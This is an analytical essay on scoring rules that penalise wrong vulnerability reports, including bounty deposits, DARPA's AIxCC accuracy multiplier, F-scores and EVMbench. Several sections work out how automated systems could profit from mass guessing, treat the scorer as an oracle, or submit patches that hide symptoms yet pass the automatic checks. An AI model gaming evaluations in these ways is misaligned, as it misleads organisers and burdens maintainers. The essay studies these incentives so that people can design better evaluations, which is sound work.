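At least two programmes already charge for submissions. Sherlock takes a $250 deposit for each submission to its bug bounties, which are separate from its audit contests, and returns it if the report is valid, according to its *Web3 Bug Bounty Programs Explained*, a promotional article from October 2025. Sherlock's *Bug Bounty Platform Rules* exclude refunds for flaws that are publicly known or were reported in an earlier audit. A researcher therefore has to estimate the chance that her finding is both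 real and new. If she is 90% sure that it is real but only 50% sure that it is new, her chance of getting the deposit back is about 45%.

Ethereum, a blockchain network, charges a fee that is not refunded, even for valid reports. Before its bounty form will accept a report, the sender has to "burn", or permanently destroy, a small amount of ether, the network's currency. Cohen warns that swindlers could set up sham bounties, collect the fees and never pay a reward. Burning the money addresses this danger because the organiser receives none of it, so the fee gives the organiser no reason to attract bad reports or reject good ones.

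Neither programme's rules include figures for how many reports the charge has deterred, or how many of those were real. A reader commenting on Stenberg's *Death by a thousand slops* suggests charging a small fee only to new users without enough reputation, which the organiser could refund if the report is valid. Established researchers would pay nothing, and people could no longer guess for free by opening another account.

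### A model of checking before reporting

Laszka and colleagues treat invalid reports as a failure to check. In their model, a hacker spends time *t* searching and finds *D*(*t*) potential vulnerabilities, of which a fraction Φ are real. She can then spend time *s* checking, which settles the status of *I*(*s*) of them. She reports the ones that she has confirmed and everything that she hasn't checked. If the bounty is *b* and her time is worth *W* per unit, her payoff is

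$$b\,\Phi D(t)-W(t+s)$$

Checking appears only as a cost, so without a further rule she does none. The organisation, meanwhile, pays to process every invalid report.

If the organisation deducts δ for each invalid report, checking one more potential vulnerability saves her δ(1 − Φ) on average. She goes on checking until the saving no longer covers her time, when

$$\delta(1-\Phi)\,I'(s)=W$$

Here *I*′(*s*) is the number of findings she can settle per extra unit of time, which falls as she moves on to harder ones.

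In a numerical example where 20% of discoveries were real, Laszka and colleagues compared this deduction with a reputation threshold and a limit on reports. When all hackers were equally good at checking, the best threshold raised the organisation's net benefit by 70%, the deduction by 69% and the limit by 55%. They then added a group of hackers who needed eight times as long to check the same number of findings.

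| Rule | Gain with one kind of hacker | Gain with two kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Reputation threshold | 70% | 31% |
| Limit on reports | 55% | 13% |
| Deduction for each invalid report | 69% | 52% |

A threshold requires the same accuracy from everyone, so slow checkers must spend far more time to meet it or give up. Under a deduction, each hacker can stop when more checking is no longer worth the effort. A badly set limit on reports could also leave the organisation worse off than no rule at all. This is consistent with the earlier point that the right quota depends on how many good findings each entrant has.

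Laszka and colleagues invented the parameters behind these percentages rather than fitting them to any bounty's records, so the ranking is more useful than the percentages themselves. The model also doesn't let a hacker hold back a finding that she hasn't checked. It shows that a rule can drive people away from searching when bounties are low, but it can't show how many real but uncertain findings a deduction would stop hackers from submitting.

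The cost of checking is the figure that differs most between automated systems and human researchers. Theori's system spent about $0.80 investigating a suspected flaw in detail. If 80% of such suspicions were false and an investigation always settled the matter, a deduction of $1 per invalid report would be enough to justify the cost of investigating. On the same assumptions, the deduction would have to be $250 for the researcher who needs four hours at $50 an hour.

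## Accuracy multipliers and precision scores

An accuracy multiplier, unlike a fixed penalty, reduces a system's total score by a percentage that grows as more of its submissions turn out wrong. The multiplier in the AIxCC final is lenient, since a system keeps 94% of its points even when half its submissions are wrong.

### The formula in the AIxCC final

DARPA scores each challenge separately and adds up the results. For one challenge,

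$$\text{score}=AM\times(\text{proof}+\text{patch}+\text{SARIF}+\text{bundle points})$$

$$AM=1-(1-r)^4,\qquad r=\frac{\text{accurate}}{\text{accurate}+\text{inaccurate}}$$

The accuracy ratio *r* is the share of counted submissions that are correct. A few kinds of submission, such as a second working proof of the same flaw, count as neither correct nor incorrect.

The share of wrong submissions is 1 − *r*. Raising it to the fourth power makes a small share negligible (10% becomes 0.01%) but leaves a large one substantial (90% becomes 66%).

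| Accuracy ratio *r* | Wrong submissions per correct one | AM | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.9999 | 0.01% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.94 | 6% |
| 0.4 | 1.5 | 0.87 | 13% |
| 0.25 | 3 | 0.68 | 32% |
| 0.1 | 9 | 0.34 | 66% |

A system loses half its points only when its accuracy falls to about 16%, or more than five wrong submissions for each correct one.

DARPA says the multiplier is meant to measure and encourage accuracy, and to cancel out any points a system might gain from inaccurate submissions, so that brute force gives no advantage. According to Zhang and colleagues, the shape of the curve is a compromise between letting teams explore new techniques and keeping their systems practical. The compromise favours exploration, because a system that improves its accuracy from 50% to 90% without finding anything new raises its score by less than 7%.

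*All You Need Is A Fuzzing Brain* (Sheng, Xu and colleagues, 2025), the finalist team's account of its own system, gives the formula as 1 − (1 − *r*)/4, with a division where the official guide has a fourth power. Under the division, a system could never lose more than a quarter of its points, however much it guessed. Zhang and colleagues give losses of 6% at 50% accuracy and 13% at 40%, which match the fourth power, whereas the division would give 12.5% and 15%. Three people worked on both papers, so the division is probably a typesetting slip.

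### From a count of errors to a ratio

The first version of the multiplier ignored correct submissions altogether. In DARPA's *Artificial Intelligence Cyber Challenge (AIxCC) Request for Comments (RFC)* (2023), it depended only on *n*, the number of inaccurate submissions a team made over the whole competition:

$$AM=\phi\,\sigma\!\left(\frac{\delta-n}{\mu}\right),\qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

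The function σ is an S-shaped curve, so the multiplier stays high for the first few errors, drops steeply around *n* = δ and then levels off near zero. The constant μ sets how steep the drop is, and φ scales the curve so that a team with no errors has a multiplier of 1. DARPA left all three values to be settled before the competition, with δ depending on the number of challenges and vulnerabilities.

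With invented values of δ = 50 and μ = 10, a team with 20 errors would keep 96% of its points, a team with 50 would keep half, and the system in the running example, which had 92 errors after sending its extra guesses, would keep 1.5%. OpenSSF said at the time that the multiplier was meant to stop teams from reporting large numbers of vulnerabilities without validating them.

The draft rules also required a system to name the sanitizer (a tool that detects a particular kind of error) that its proof would trigger. In January 2024, Trail of Bits warned in *Our thoughts on AIxCC's competition format* that overly fine categories could penalise systems for correct findings. A single flaw might fit the standard definitions of an out-of-bounds write, an out-of-bounds read and an improper buffer operation. If the organisers accepted only one of these labels, a system that found the flaw but chose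 another would lose the points for the proof and some of its accuracy. Trail of Bits, whose system later reached the final, asked for broader categories.

DARPA's *AIxCC Semifinal Competition (ASC) Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2024) kept both the S-shaped curve and the requirement to name the right sanitizer. The guide describes the multiplier as a penalty for systems that guess or use the scoring system as an oracle. To make the oracle less useful, DARPA also withheld whether a patch had fixed the flaw, though a system could learn that the patch had failed to apply or build. If teams were still tied after two other comparisons, the team with the fewest invalid submissions would rank higher.

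Counting errors across the whole competition has two drawbacks. First, a system that gets 20 of 200 submissions wrong receives the same multiplier as one that gets all 20 of its submissions wrong. Second, many errors on one challenge reduce the points from all the others. With the invented constants, a system that made 100 mistakes on one challenge and none on 40 others would keep less than 1% of its total.

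For the final, DARPA replaced the count with a ratio and applied it to one challenge at a time. It said it used a ratio because the number of opportunities to score varies between challenges. The same burst of 100 errors would then affect only the challenge where it happened. But with a ratio, each new correct submission also partly offsets earlier errors, whereas under the old rule an error stayed on the count whatever the system did next.

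### What one more error costs

DARPA published the formula but did not work out when a guess is worth making. The figures below are calculated from the formula, not taken from the results of the final. They use full point values and ignore any bundle that a new submission would make possible.

Suppose a system has *a* accurate and *i* inaccurate submissions on a challenge and has earned *S* points before the multiplier. One more wrong submission costs it

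$$S\left[\left(\frac{i+1}{a+i+1}\right)^4-\left(\frac{i}{a+i}\right)^4\right]$$

With two proofs and two patches, all correct, the system has 4 accurate submissions worth 16 points. A first error would lower the score by 16 × (1/5)⁴, or about 0.03 points, while another working patch would add 6. The break-even probability of success is therefore 0.4%, so the system should submit even a patch with a 1% chance of working.

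After four errors, its accuracy is 50% and its score is 15. A fifth error would cost 0.52 points. A working patch would add 6.14 points, slightly more than its face value, because it also raises the multiplier on the points already earned. The break-even probability rises to about 8%.

| Errors so far | Cost of another error | Break-even: 6-point patch | Break-even: 2-point proof | Break-even: 1-point verdict |
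|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03 | 0.4% | 1.3% | 2.5% |
| 1 | 0.17 | 2.8% | 7.9% | 14.5% |
| 4 | 0.52 | 7.9% | 18.6% | 28.2% |
| 16 | 0.32 | 5.8% | 11.3% | 14.8% |
| 36 | 0.11 | 3.2% | 6.0% | 7.6% |

The thresholds rise and then fall. By its 36th error, the system has lost two thirds of its 16 points, and another error can't lower its score much further. The multiplier therefore does little to deter a system that has already made many guesses, whereas a fixed penalty deducts the same number of points for the 37th error as for the first.

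An error loses the same number of points whatever the submission was worth, so low-value submissions need more confidence. The highest threshold in the table for a SARIF verdict is still only 28%. A well-calibrated system that picks the likelier of two answers is right at least half the time, so it has no reason to leave an alert unanswered. The program that answers "correct" to all 13 alerts has no reason to either. If it sent nothing else and each alert belonged to a different challenge, its five errors would fall on challenges where it had no points to lose, and it would keep all 8 points. Even if all 13 alerts belonged to one challenge, the multiplier would be 0.98 and the program would keep 7.8 points.

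When a system has made many submissions, the cost of one more error is close to

$$\frac{S}{a}\times 4\,r^2(1-r)^3$$

Here *S*/*a* is the average value of an accurate submission. The rest of the expression is largest at *r* = 0.4, where it equals 0.138. An error therefore lowers the score by at most about 14% of the average value of an accurate submission, and by only 0.3% at 90% accuracy. For a finding of average value, the break-even probability is at most roughly 11%, compared with 94% in SV-COMP.

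Because redundant submissions reduce the multiplier, Sheng and colleagues removed duplicates and allowed at most five patches for each vulnerability. This was stricter than the formula required. Suppose the system had proved the only flaw in a challenge and then sent four patches that failed to fix it. A fifth patch that worked would earn 6 points and allow a 4-point bundle, while another failure would reduce the score by 0.15. The fifth attempt was therefore worth making if its chance of success was above 1.5%, and a sixth would have been worth making at an even lower chance.

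A wrong submission doesn't immediately lower a system's score on a challenge if that score is still zero, but it reduces the multiplier applied to any points the system earns there later. For example, ten failures followed by a working 6-point patch give an accuracy of 1 in 11 and a multiplier of 0.32, so the patch adds only 1.9 points. A system that is likely to score therefore benefits from avoiding wrong submissions from the start.

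An accuracy multiplier gives a system that expects to find nothing no reason to avoid submitting false proofs, because it has no points to reduce. On a challenge with no planted flaw, a system without points could have submitted any number of them without penalty, which is the opposite of what a maintainer would want. A fixed deduction would have penalised each one.

### Guessing at one flaw and guessing at many

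Whether mass guessing helps a system depends on how many flaws it can hit. Suppose the system with 4 accurate submissions and 16 points tries 100 different patches for the same flaw, and one of them works. It has now earned 22 points, but its accuracy of 5 in 104 reduces its score to 3.9. If it had needed 1,000 attempts, its score would have been 0.4. Only one patch can succeed, so further guesses drive the score towards zero. The multiplier therefore penalises this kind of brute force, as DARPA intended.

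Suppose a system has an unlimited supply of suspected flaws, each in a different place, and 10% of them are real. Every batch of ten reports contains one correct finding and nine false ones. Accuracy stays at 10% and the multiplier at 0.34, so each batch adds 0.34*v* to the score, where *v* is the value of a correct finding. After 100 batches, the system has scored 34*v* and submitted 900 false reports. Lower precision reduces the gain from each batch but never makes it negative. A fixed deduction of more than *v*/9 per false report would make every batch lower the score.

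Even a careful system could gain by adding such a source. If it starts with 20 correct findings and no errors, the first two batches raise its score from 20*v* to 21.1*v*. The next few lower it to about 20.5*v*, and then it rises again. After 50 batches the score is 30.7*v*, but whoever reads the reports has 450 false ones to go through.

The system in the running example falls between these cases. Before sending its 92 guesses, it had 6 correct findings out of 8, for a score of 5.98*v*. Afterwards it had 8 out of 100, for a score of 2.27*v*. The multiplier lowered its score about as much as a fixed fine of 0.06*v* for each wrong guess would have.

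The AIxCC final had an average of 1.3 planted flaws per challenge. With so few targets, a system that kept guessing would soon run out of flaws to find, and its accuracy would fall. An accuracy multiplier suits a contest like this better than a search for minor flaws in a large, neglected code base, where a system might easily maintain 10% accuracy over hundreds of reports.

### F-scores, minimum precision and the OWASP score

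Researchers who compare detection tools often use the F-score, which combines precision and recall in a single number. The commonest version, F1, is their harmonic mean:

$$F_1=\frac{2\times\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}=\frac{2\times\text{correct findings}}{\text{findings submitted}+\text{flaws that exist}}$$

The second form implies that an extra submission raises F1 on average if its chance of being right exceeds half the current F1. In the running example, the system has 6 correct findings out of 8 and the program has 10 flaws, so F1 is 0.67. The system should submit another finding only if that finding has at least a 33% chance of being right. Under the AIxCC multiplier, the threshold for the same system is only about 5%.

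An organiser can adjust this threshold by giving recall more or less weight. The threshold is 12.5% with F2, which favours recall, and 57% with F0.5, which favours precision. But every F-score depends on the total number of flaws, which DARPA couldn't know because it also rewarded the discovery of flaws it hadn't planted. The accuracy multiplier can be calculated from just the numbers of right and wrong submissions.

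A minimum precision is a simpler rule. The organiser disqualifies any system below, say, 50% and ranks the rest by what they found. As with the reputation thresholds of the audit contests, errors go unpunished up to a limit. Luck also matters when there are few submissions. A system that is right 60% of the time and submits 10 findings has a 17% chance of finishing below 50%. With 100 findings, the chance is about 2%. Under the multiplier, a system that slips from 50% accuracy to 40% loses 7% of its points rather than all of them.

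In the OWASP Benchmark, a set of test programs from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, each test case either contains a particular flaw or only looks as if it does. A tool's score is its true-positive rate, the share of flawed cases it flags, minus its false-positive rate, the share of sound cases it flags. A tool that flags 80% of the flawed cases and 30% of the sound ones scores 50%. A tool that flags everything or nothing scores zero, and one that flags at random scores zero on average.

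This makes indiscriminate guessing worthless, but flagging a case still raises the expected score whenever that case is more likely than average to be flawed. The threshold therefore depends on the share of cases that are flawed. It is 50% if half the cases are flawed, and 0.1% in a program with 10 real flaws among 10,000 possible locations.

The table applies four rules to the running example. The last row assumes that the program has 10,000 such places.

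| Rule | 6 right, 2 wrong | 8 right, 92 wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Points × accuracy multiplier | 5.98*v* | 2.27*v* |
| F1 | 0.67 | 0.15 |
| Points, with a minimum precision of 50% | 6*v* | 0 |
| True-positive rate minus false-positive rate | 60% | 79% |

Only the last rule rewards the 92 guesses. They include two of the 10 real flaws, which raises the true-positive rate by 20 percentage points. The other 90 are false, but they raise the false-positive rate by less than one point because there are 9,990 sound places. A maintainer who had to read all 100 reports would probably not think the system had improved.

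In most vulnerability contests, nobody could calculate a false-positive rate, which is the number of false claims a system made divided by the number it could have made. The OWASP Benchmark has a fixed list of cases, so the cases that have no vulnerability can be counted. In most contests, a proof of vulnerability can be any string of bytes and a patch can be any change to the source code, so there is no total to divide by.

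An organiser could calculate a false-positive rate using a unit such as a line of code, but the rate would depend on the unit chosen. Zhang and colleagues put curl at 240,000 lines and Wireshark, a program for inspecting network traffic, at 4.9 million. With 92 false claims, each about a different line, the false-positive rate would be 0.04% in curl and 0.002% in Wireshark, although the claims would take just as long to read. Precision avoids this problem because it counts only the claims a system makes.

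SARIF verdicts are an exception because the AIxCC organisers knew which of their alerts were valid, so both rates can be calculated. The program that always answers "correct" would have true-positive and false-positive rates of 100%. It would score zero on the OWASP measure, whereas it could have kept about 8 points in the final.

### EVMbench

Some newer tests of AI agents do not penalise false positives. EVMbench, which OpenAI, the investment firm Paradigm and the security company OtterSec released in February 2026, tests how well agents find, fix and exploit flaws in smart contracts. It uses 120 vulnerabilities from 40 Code4rena audits. In the detection task, an agent writes a report on the code, and a language model checks it for the known vulnerabilities. The agent is graded on recall, the share of those vulnerabilities that appear in its report.

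Peng, Wu and Zhou (2026), in *Re-Evaluating EVMBench*, ran the detection task on 26 combinations of model and supporting software. The best found 47.5% of the vulnerabilities, close to the 45.6% in the original results. An agent that found 57 of the 120 vulnerabilities would score 47.5% whether it made 60 claims or 6,000, so the break-even probability for reporting a claim is effectively zero. We therefore can't tell from these scores whether one agent understands the code better than another or just lists more suspicions.

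The grading model may add to the advantage of a long report. If it sometimes accepts a vague description as a match, an agent that makes more claims has more chances to benefit. Peng and colleagues found the grader 99.2% accurate, but they also found that newer models were less prone to giving undeserved credit.

Peng and colleagues also tested agents on 22 real attacks that took place after the models were released. The best agent detected 65% of the flaws, but none of the 110 attempts to exploit one succeeded. To pass the detection test, an agent only had to describe the flaw somewhere in its report. To pass the exploitation test, it had to produce transactions that made a profit when the researchers replayed them. The gap shows how much less an agent has to do to pass the detection test, but it doesn't measure false claims, because an agent may describe a real flaw and still fail at the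 harder task of exploiting it.

Peng and colleagues acknowledge that current benchmarks, including their own, measure only recall and don't penalise false positives. They conclude that agents are probably further from replacing auditors than the scores suggest, and they recommend that human auditors filter the agents' findings. The auditors would then have to weed out the false positives that the benchmark doesn't count. SV-COMP, however, still penalised false positives in 2026.

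Adding a precision score to EVMbench would be difficult because its answer key lists only the flaws that auditors found, and an agent might report a real one that they missed. If the organisers treated every unlisted claim as false, they would penalise the discoveries that a security team would most want. Otherwise, somebody would have to judge each unlisted claim. In AIxCC, a crash in the harness could confirm an unplanted flaw. Replaying a profitable attack could likewise confirm an unlisted flaw in a smart contract, but only if the agent had managed to exploit it.

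## Which submissions count as wrong

Organisers have to decide which submissions are wrong before they can calculate accuracy, and that decision can matter more than the formula. Lacrosse's system malfunctioned and sent more than 1,200 proofs of one vulnerability. It lost no accuracy for the repeats because they didn't count under the rules of the AIxCC final. Under the version DARPA had published three months earlier, in March 2025, each repeat would have been an error, and the system would have kept about 0.5% of its points on that challenge.

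### The three lists

The rules for the scored round, which DARPA published in June 2025, sort submissions into accurate, inaccurate and not counted.

| Submission | Accurate | Inaccurate | Not counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof | One working proof of each flaw | Doesn't reliably cause a crash | Other working proofs of the same flaw; crashes caused only by the harness |
| Patch | Selected for scoring | Fails to apply or build, fixes no known flaw, breaks a rule or is surplus | Builds but fails the functional tests |
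| SARIF verdict | The last one, if right | The last one, if wrong, and all earlier ones | None |
| Bundle | Correct, one for each flaw | Wrong or duplicate | None |

DARPA also ignores errors by its own servers and badly formatted submissions, which can't earn a system any points.

Whether a failed patch counts against a system depends partly on what the system can test for itself. DARPA supplies the tools to apply a patch and build the program, so the March guide makes systems "responsible for filtering out" patches that fail at either step. But a system may be unable to run the functional tests, and developers routinely submit a change, see which automatic tests fail and revise it. DARPA therefore lets systems do the same without losing accuracy.

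A patch that breaks the program doesn't lower a team's accuracy, but one that leaves the program working without removing the flaw does. This makes sense for a real project, where automatic tests would reject the broken patch but a maintainer might have to discover that the other one didn't fix the flaw. According to Zhang and colleagues, one finalist, 42-b3yond-6ug, skipped the projects' own tests when checking its patches. Under these rules, it could lose time and points by doing so, but its accuracy wouldn't suffer.

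### From the semifinal to the final

DARPA became more lenient about repeated proofs and failed tests, but not about repeated patches.

| Submission | Semifinal, 2024 | Final, March 2025 | Final, June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another working proof of the same flaw | Inaccurate | Inaccurate | Not counted |
| Patch that builds but fails functional tests | Inaccurate | Not counted | Not counted |
| Surplus patch for the same flaw | Inaccurate | Inaccurate | Inaccurate |
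| Replaced SARIF verdict | No such task | Inaccurate | Inaccurate |

In the semifinal, DARPA counted a patch as inaccurate if it scored zero. This included patches that failed functional tests, even though DARPA kept some of those tests private. A second patch for the same flaw also counted as inaccurate, even if it worked, so a system that fixed a flaw on its second attempt had two inaccurate patches.

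A system in the semifinal also needed an accepted proof of its own before it could submit a patch. Zhang and colleagues describe this as a design flaw that disadvantaged systems good at patching but weak at discovery. DARPA dropped the requirement for the final.

The March rules treated duplicate proofs more strictly and also had a harsher multiplier. It squared the share of wrong submissions instead of raising it to the fourth power, so a system with 50% accuracy would have lost 25% of its points rather than 6%. The March lists left out SARIF verdicts, although under another passage repeated verdicts would reduce accuracy. DARPA added verdicts to the lists in June, 20 days before the scored round began.

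### Duplicate proofs

In the final, a duplicate proof could lower a system's score. DARPA scored the last working proof of each flaw, and later proofs were worth less, so a duplicate replaced an earlier proof that was worth more. Systems gained nothing by waiting to submit a new proof. Zhang and colleagues report that all seven finalists submitted each unique proof as soon as possible and tried to filter out duplicates.

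Filtering can remove real findings, because different flaws may produce similar crashes. The organisers planted five overflows in one function of shadowsocks-libev, a network proxy, and the crashes differed only in their line numbers. Zhang and colleagues found that filters which grouped crashes by function merged them. In PDFBox, a Java library for PDF files, several planted flaws made the program hang until it timed out. Their crash reports were nearly identical, so filters merged those flaws too.

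The June change made it much safer to submit a doubtful crash. In the earlier example, a system has 4 accurate submissions worth 16 points, all sent immediately. With 90% of the time left, it finds another crash in a function where it has already proved a flaw. If the flaw is new, the proof adds 1.9 points. If it is a duplicate, it replaces a 2-point proof and the system loses 0.1 points. Submitting is worthwhile if the chance that the flaw is new exceeds 5%. Under the March rules, the duplicate would also have counted as an error, for a total loss of 0.74 points, and the chance would have had to exceed 28%.

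Lacrosse's filter compared hashes, which are short fingerprints of a file's contents. Two inputs that differ by one byte normally have different hashes even if they trigger the same flaw, which may be why the filter didn't stop the 1,200 proofs.

Duplicates also help the organisers because each one is another test for patches. In March, DARPA planned to use only the proofs that scored, but from June it could use any working proof, whether or not it scored.

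### Surplus patches and revised verdicts

A maintainer has to choose between two patches for the same flaw, even though two proofs of it may both be useful. DARPA therefore selects a set of patches from everything a system has submitted on a challenge. It gives priority to patches that fix specific flaws, then looks for the smallest set that fixes the most flaws, and prefers later patches to earlier ones. Any patch left out counts as inaccurate, even if it works.

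A system can still replace a patch with a better one, but doing so can lower its score. Suppose it sent its first patch immediately, worth 6 points if it works, and now has another that is certain to work, with 80% of the time left. If both work, DARPA awards 5.4 points for the later one and counts the first as an error. Ignoring the small effect on accuracy, sending the replacement is worthwhile only if the first patch has more than a 10% chance of failing. If a replacement fails, the first patch can still score.

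According to Zhang and colleagues, four of the seven teams calculated the smallest set of patches that would stop all the crashes they had found. This avoids surplus patches, but it can lower a team's score. Some systems wrote a single patch that fixed all five overflows in shadowsocks-libev. Under DARPA's formula, that patch is worth at most 6 points, while five separate patches, one per overflow, are worth up to 30. A maintainer might well prefer the single patch, since the five flaws were the same mistake repeated.

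Revising a SARIF verdict is riskier, because a wrong revision cancels a correct answer.

| First verdict | System keeps it | System reverses it |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 1 accurate | 2 inaccurate |
| Wrong | 1 inaccurate | 1 accurate, 1 inaccurate |

Correcting a wrong verdict adds an accurate submission without adding an error, because the first verdict counts as inaccurate whether or not the system changes it. A system that finds good evidence against its first answer should therefore change it. Theori's system initially called an alert incorrect if the alert matched none of the suspected flaws in its database, then changed the verdict if new evidence appeared.

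The same arithmetic means the rule does little to stop a system from using the result of its first attempt as an oracle. A system that learned its first verdict was wrong and then sent the other one would keep 94% of the point if it had no other submissions on that challenge. To stop this, the organisers would need to withhold the result of the first attempt.

### Testing patches against rivals' proofs

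A patch can pass all of a system's own tests and still count as wrong in the final scoring, because it must also stop the crashes found by rivals and the organisers.

DARPA's guide gives an example with four teams, A to D. Teams A and D each submit one proof of the first vulnerability, team B submits two, and the challenge's author supplies a fifth. Team A can test its patch against its own proof, but the patch also has to stop the other four crashes. If it had a 95% chance of stopping each of those, independently of the others, it would have an 81% chance of stopping all four, so about one patch in five would fail despite passing team A's test.

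This makes the check more thorough, because a patch that blocks one input may leave open another route to the same flaw. It also makes a team's accuracy depend partly on what its rivals find. If no other team finds the flaw, the patch is tested only against team A's own proof and the author's. A weak patch may then pass when an equally weak patch for a popular target would fail.

The rule even gives a team with a thorough patch a reason to submit many different proofs of the same flaw, in the hope that one of them defeats a rival's patch. Sending these duplicates together would barely lower the team's score. There is no evidence that a finalist did this deliberately, and DARPA warned teams against exploiting the scoring rules without addressing vulnerabilities.

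Several teams tested their patches more strictly before submitting them, which reduces the risk that a patch will fail against a rival's proof. Zhang and colleagues found that Team Atlanta, the eventual winner, wrote each patch using one proof, then tested it against all the proofs it had. Shellphish, another finalist, spent five minutes searching the patched program for new crashes.

### Wrong patches that pass the checks

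A penalty can deter only errors that the checker detects, and automatic checks can miss many. In the patching experiment mentioned earlier, Zhang and colleagues tested both Claude Code and MultiRetrieval, a simple Team Atlanta agent that searches the code and writes a patch.

For each of the 63 planted vulnerabilities, the researchers gave both programs a working proof, the sanitizer's report and a record of the function calls leading to the crash. Each program ran three times and could generate up to three patches per run. The researchers checked automatically that the patched software built, no longer crashed on the proof and passed its functional tests. Two experts then reviewed the patches that passed.

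| Program | Passed automatic checks | Rejected by experts | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 53 | 20 (38%) | 33 |
| MultiRetrieval | 57 | 26 (46%) | 31 |

The figures appear to count vulnerabilities rather than individual patches, because the last column matches the number of vulnerabilities each program successfully patched. On automatic checks alone, MultiRetrieval would have beaten Claude Code 57 to 53. After the expert review, Claude Code led 33 to 31. Both gaps are small, but the reversal shows how a competition without expert review could pick a different winner.

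Some of the rejected patches hid the symptom and left the cause in place. When a flaw caused an infinite loop, for instance, the programs often just capped the number of repetitions. One patch to the image library libavif stopped a crash but produced the wrong colours at the edges of pictures. Another, to the service manager systemd, introduced a leak by removing a call that frees memory. The functional tests caught none of these errors.

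The final's checks were stricter than those in this experiment because DARPA also used proofs from all the teams. DARPA banned patches that merely hide a flaw, such as removing every call that frees memory so that a program can't free the same memory twice, and planned further reviews after the round. The share of accepted patches that were wrong was therefore probably lower in the final than the 38% and 46% found in this experiment. Those rates also come from older models (Claude 3.7 Sonnet for MultiRetrieval and the closest release still available for Claude Code), so they are weak evidence of how current models would perform.

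Zhang and colleagues compare these rates with 16 to 21% for the more accurate finalists. But they take the finalists' figures from the competition's record of right and wrong submissions, which would miss any bad patch DARPA had accepted. So the comparison can't show that the finalists' systems made fewer undetected errors.

Raising the penalty doesn't solve this problem. Suppose a patch has a 50% chance of being right, a 30% chance of being wrong but passing every check, and a 20% chance of failing. An organiser who wants patches that are at least 75% likely to be right might set a fixed fine of 3*v*. The system would still gain 0.8*v* − 0.6*v* = 0.2*v* on average by submitting this patch. A fine above 4*v* would deter the submission, but it would also deter submission of a patch with an 80% chance of being right and a 20% chance of failing. A better check would lower the expected score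 of the first patch without affecting the second.

### Real flaws that fail the checks

Checks can also reject real flaws. DARPA required a proof to reproduce its crash reliably, which is difficult for flaws that depend on timing or on what the program has done before. One flaw planted in systemd caused a crash only on the second run. The organisers ran each proof 100 times, so they could confirm this flaw, but Zhang and colleagues found that systems that tested their proofs only once discarded valid ones.

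Flaws that occur at random can produce an even larger gap. If an input has a 5% chance of causing a crash each time, a single test will miss it 95% of the time, but 100 independent runs have a 99.4% chance of producing at least one crash. After 100 runs, the organisers will almost certainly accept the proof if the rule requires only one crash, and almost certainly reject it if the rule requires a crash every time.

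The wrong test settings can have the same effect. A flaw planted in the video decoder dav1d was an integer overflow that one sanitizer could detect but the more commonly used one could not. Several teams' systems included the right sanitizer, but only Trail of Bits's system handled the flaw correctly. In the final, systems had to specify the sanitizer when they submitted a proof, so the right input with the wrong sanitizer could fail and count as an error.

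The accuracy multiplier gave systems little reason to discard a proof after one failed test. As calculated earlier, a system with 4 accurate submissions and no errors should submit a 2-point proof that has even a 1.3% chance of working. A system that suspected a timing problem could have submitted the proof anyway, but it would have done better to run the input another 99 times first. The extra runs would have helped it recognise real flaws without giving the organisers more false proofs to check.

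## What the AIxCC finalists did and what wrong submissions cost them

The accuracy multiplier reduced the scores of five of the seven AIxCC finalists by about a point or less each. Theori lost 16.3 points and Fuzzing Brain lost 13.5. Theori's loss dropped it from second place to third, behind Trail of Bits. However, Theori's and Fuzzing Brain's systems had both largely stopped scoring long before the end, and each probably lost more points that way than through its errors.

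### Scores before and after the multiplier

The submission counts and accuracy rates below come from Zhang and colleagues. The scores before the multiplier are the sums of each team's points on Carney's scoreboard.

| Team | Proofs counted (accuracy) | Patches counted (accuracy) | Score before multiplier | Points lost | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 43 (100%) | 37 (84%) | 393.2 | 0.4 | 392.8 |
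| Trail of Bits | 31 (90%) | 24 (79%) | 220.0 | 0.6 | 219.4 |
| Theori | 55 (62%) | 63 (32%) | 227.0 | 16.3 | 210.7 |
| Fuzzing Brain | 35 (80%) | 60 (23%) | 167.2 | 13.5 | 153.7 |
| Shellphish | 31 (90%) | 11 (100%) | 136.0 | 0.1 | 135.9 |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 45 (91%) | 4 (75%) | 105.4 | 0.3 | 105.0 |
| Lacrosse | 1 (100%) | 3 (33%) | 10.7 | 1.1 | 9.6 |

Theori led Trail of Bits by 7 points before the multiplier and trailed by 8.7 after it. No other teams changed places. Trail of Bits won $3 million and Theori $1.5 million.

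Judging by the accuracy rates, Theori submitted 21 wrong proofs and 43 wrong patches, and Fuzzing Brain submitted 7 and 46. Each team lost about a quarter of a point per error. Their working patches earned an average of 5.5 points, so one working patch offset about 22 errors, even in the two systems that lost the most points. Counting wrong verdicts and bundles as well would lower the average loss per error further.

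A team could be accurate and still finish low. Shellphish got all 11 of its patches right but came fifth, 18 points behind Fuzzing Brain, which got 14 of its 60 right.

### Patches without proofs

A system can write a patch for a suspected flaw that it hasn't managed to trigger. This lets it fix flaws that are easy to spot but hard to prove, though it has no crashing input to test the patch with. Zhang and colleagues found that the systems built by Theori, Fuzzing Brain and Lacrosse could all submit such patches, with restrictions.

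| Team | Earliest submission of an unproved patch | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Theori | After 45 minutes | Success with earlier, proved patches |
| Fuzzing Brain | Halfway through the window | Review by a language model and a 25-second search for new crashes |
| Lacrosse | 30 minutes before the deadline | Agreement among several language models |

The conditions for Lacrosse come from Trail of Bits' *AIxCC finals*, which draws on interviews the teams gave before the results. It also says Theori allowed up to two unproved patches for each proved one.

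This limit makes sense under the scoring rules. A proof, a working patch and a correct bundle give a system three accurate submissions, worth up to 12 points. If two unproved patches on the same challenge then fail, its accuracy falls to 3 in 5 and it loses 0.31 points. With twenty failures, it would lose 6.9 points. With the limit in place, an unproved patch is worth sending if it has more than about a 3% chance of working.

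Theori's chances were probably better than that. In *Two-year Recap*, lkmidas, a member of 42-b3yond-6ug, understood from Theori's interview that about half the suspected flaws that reached Theori's patch writer were false. Patches for the real flaws could still fail, but they wouldn't need to succeed often.

Theori (2025) explains that its system began writing a patch and looking for a crashing input to prove the bug at the same time, which cost more but saved time. If it found a crashing input later, it tested the patch against that input and started again if the patch failed. Delaying submission allows time for this test.

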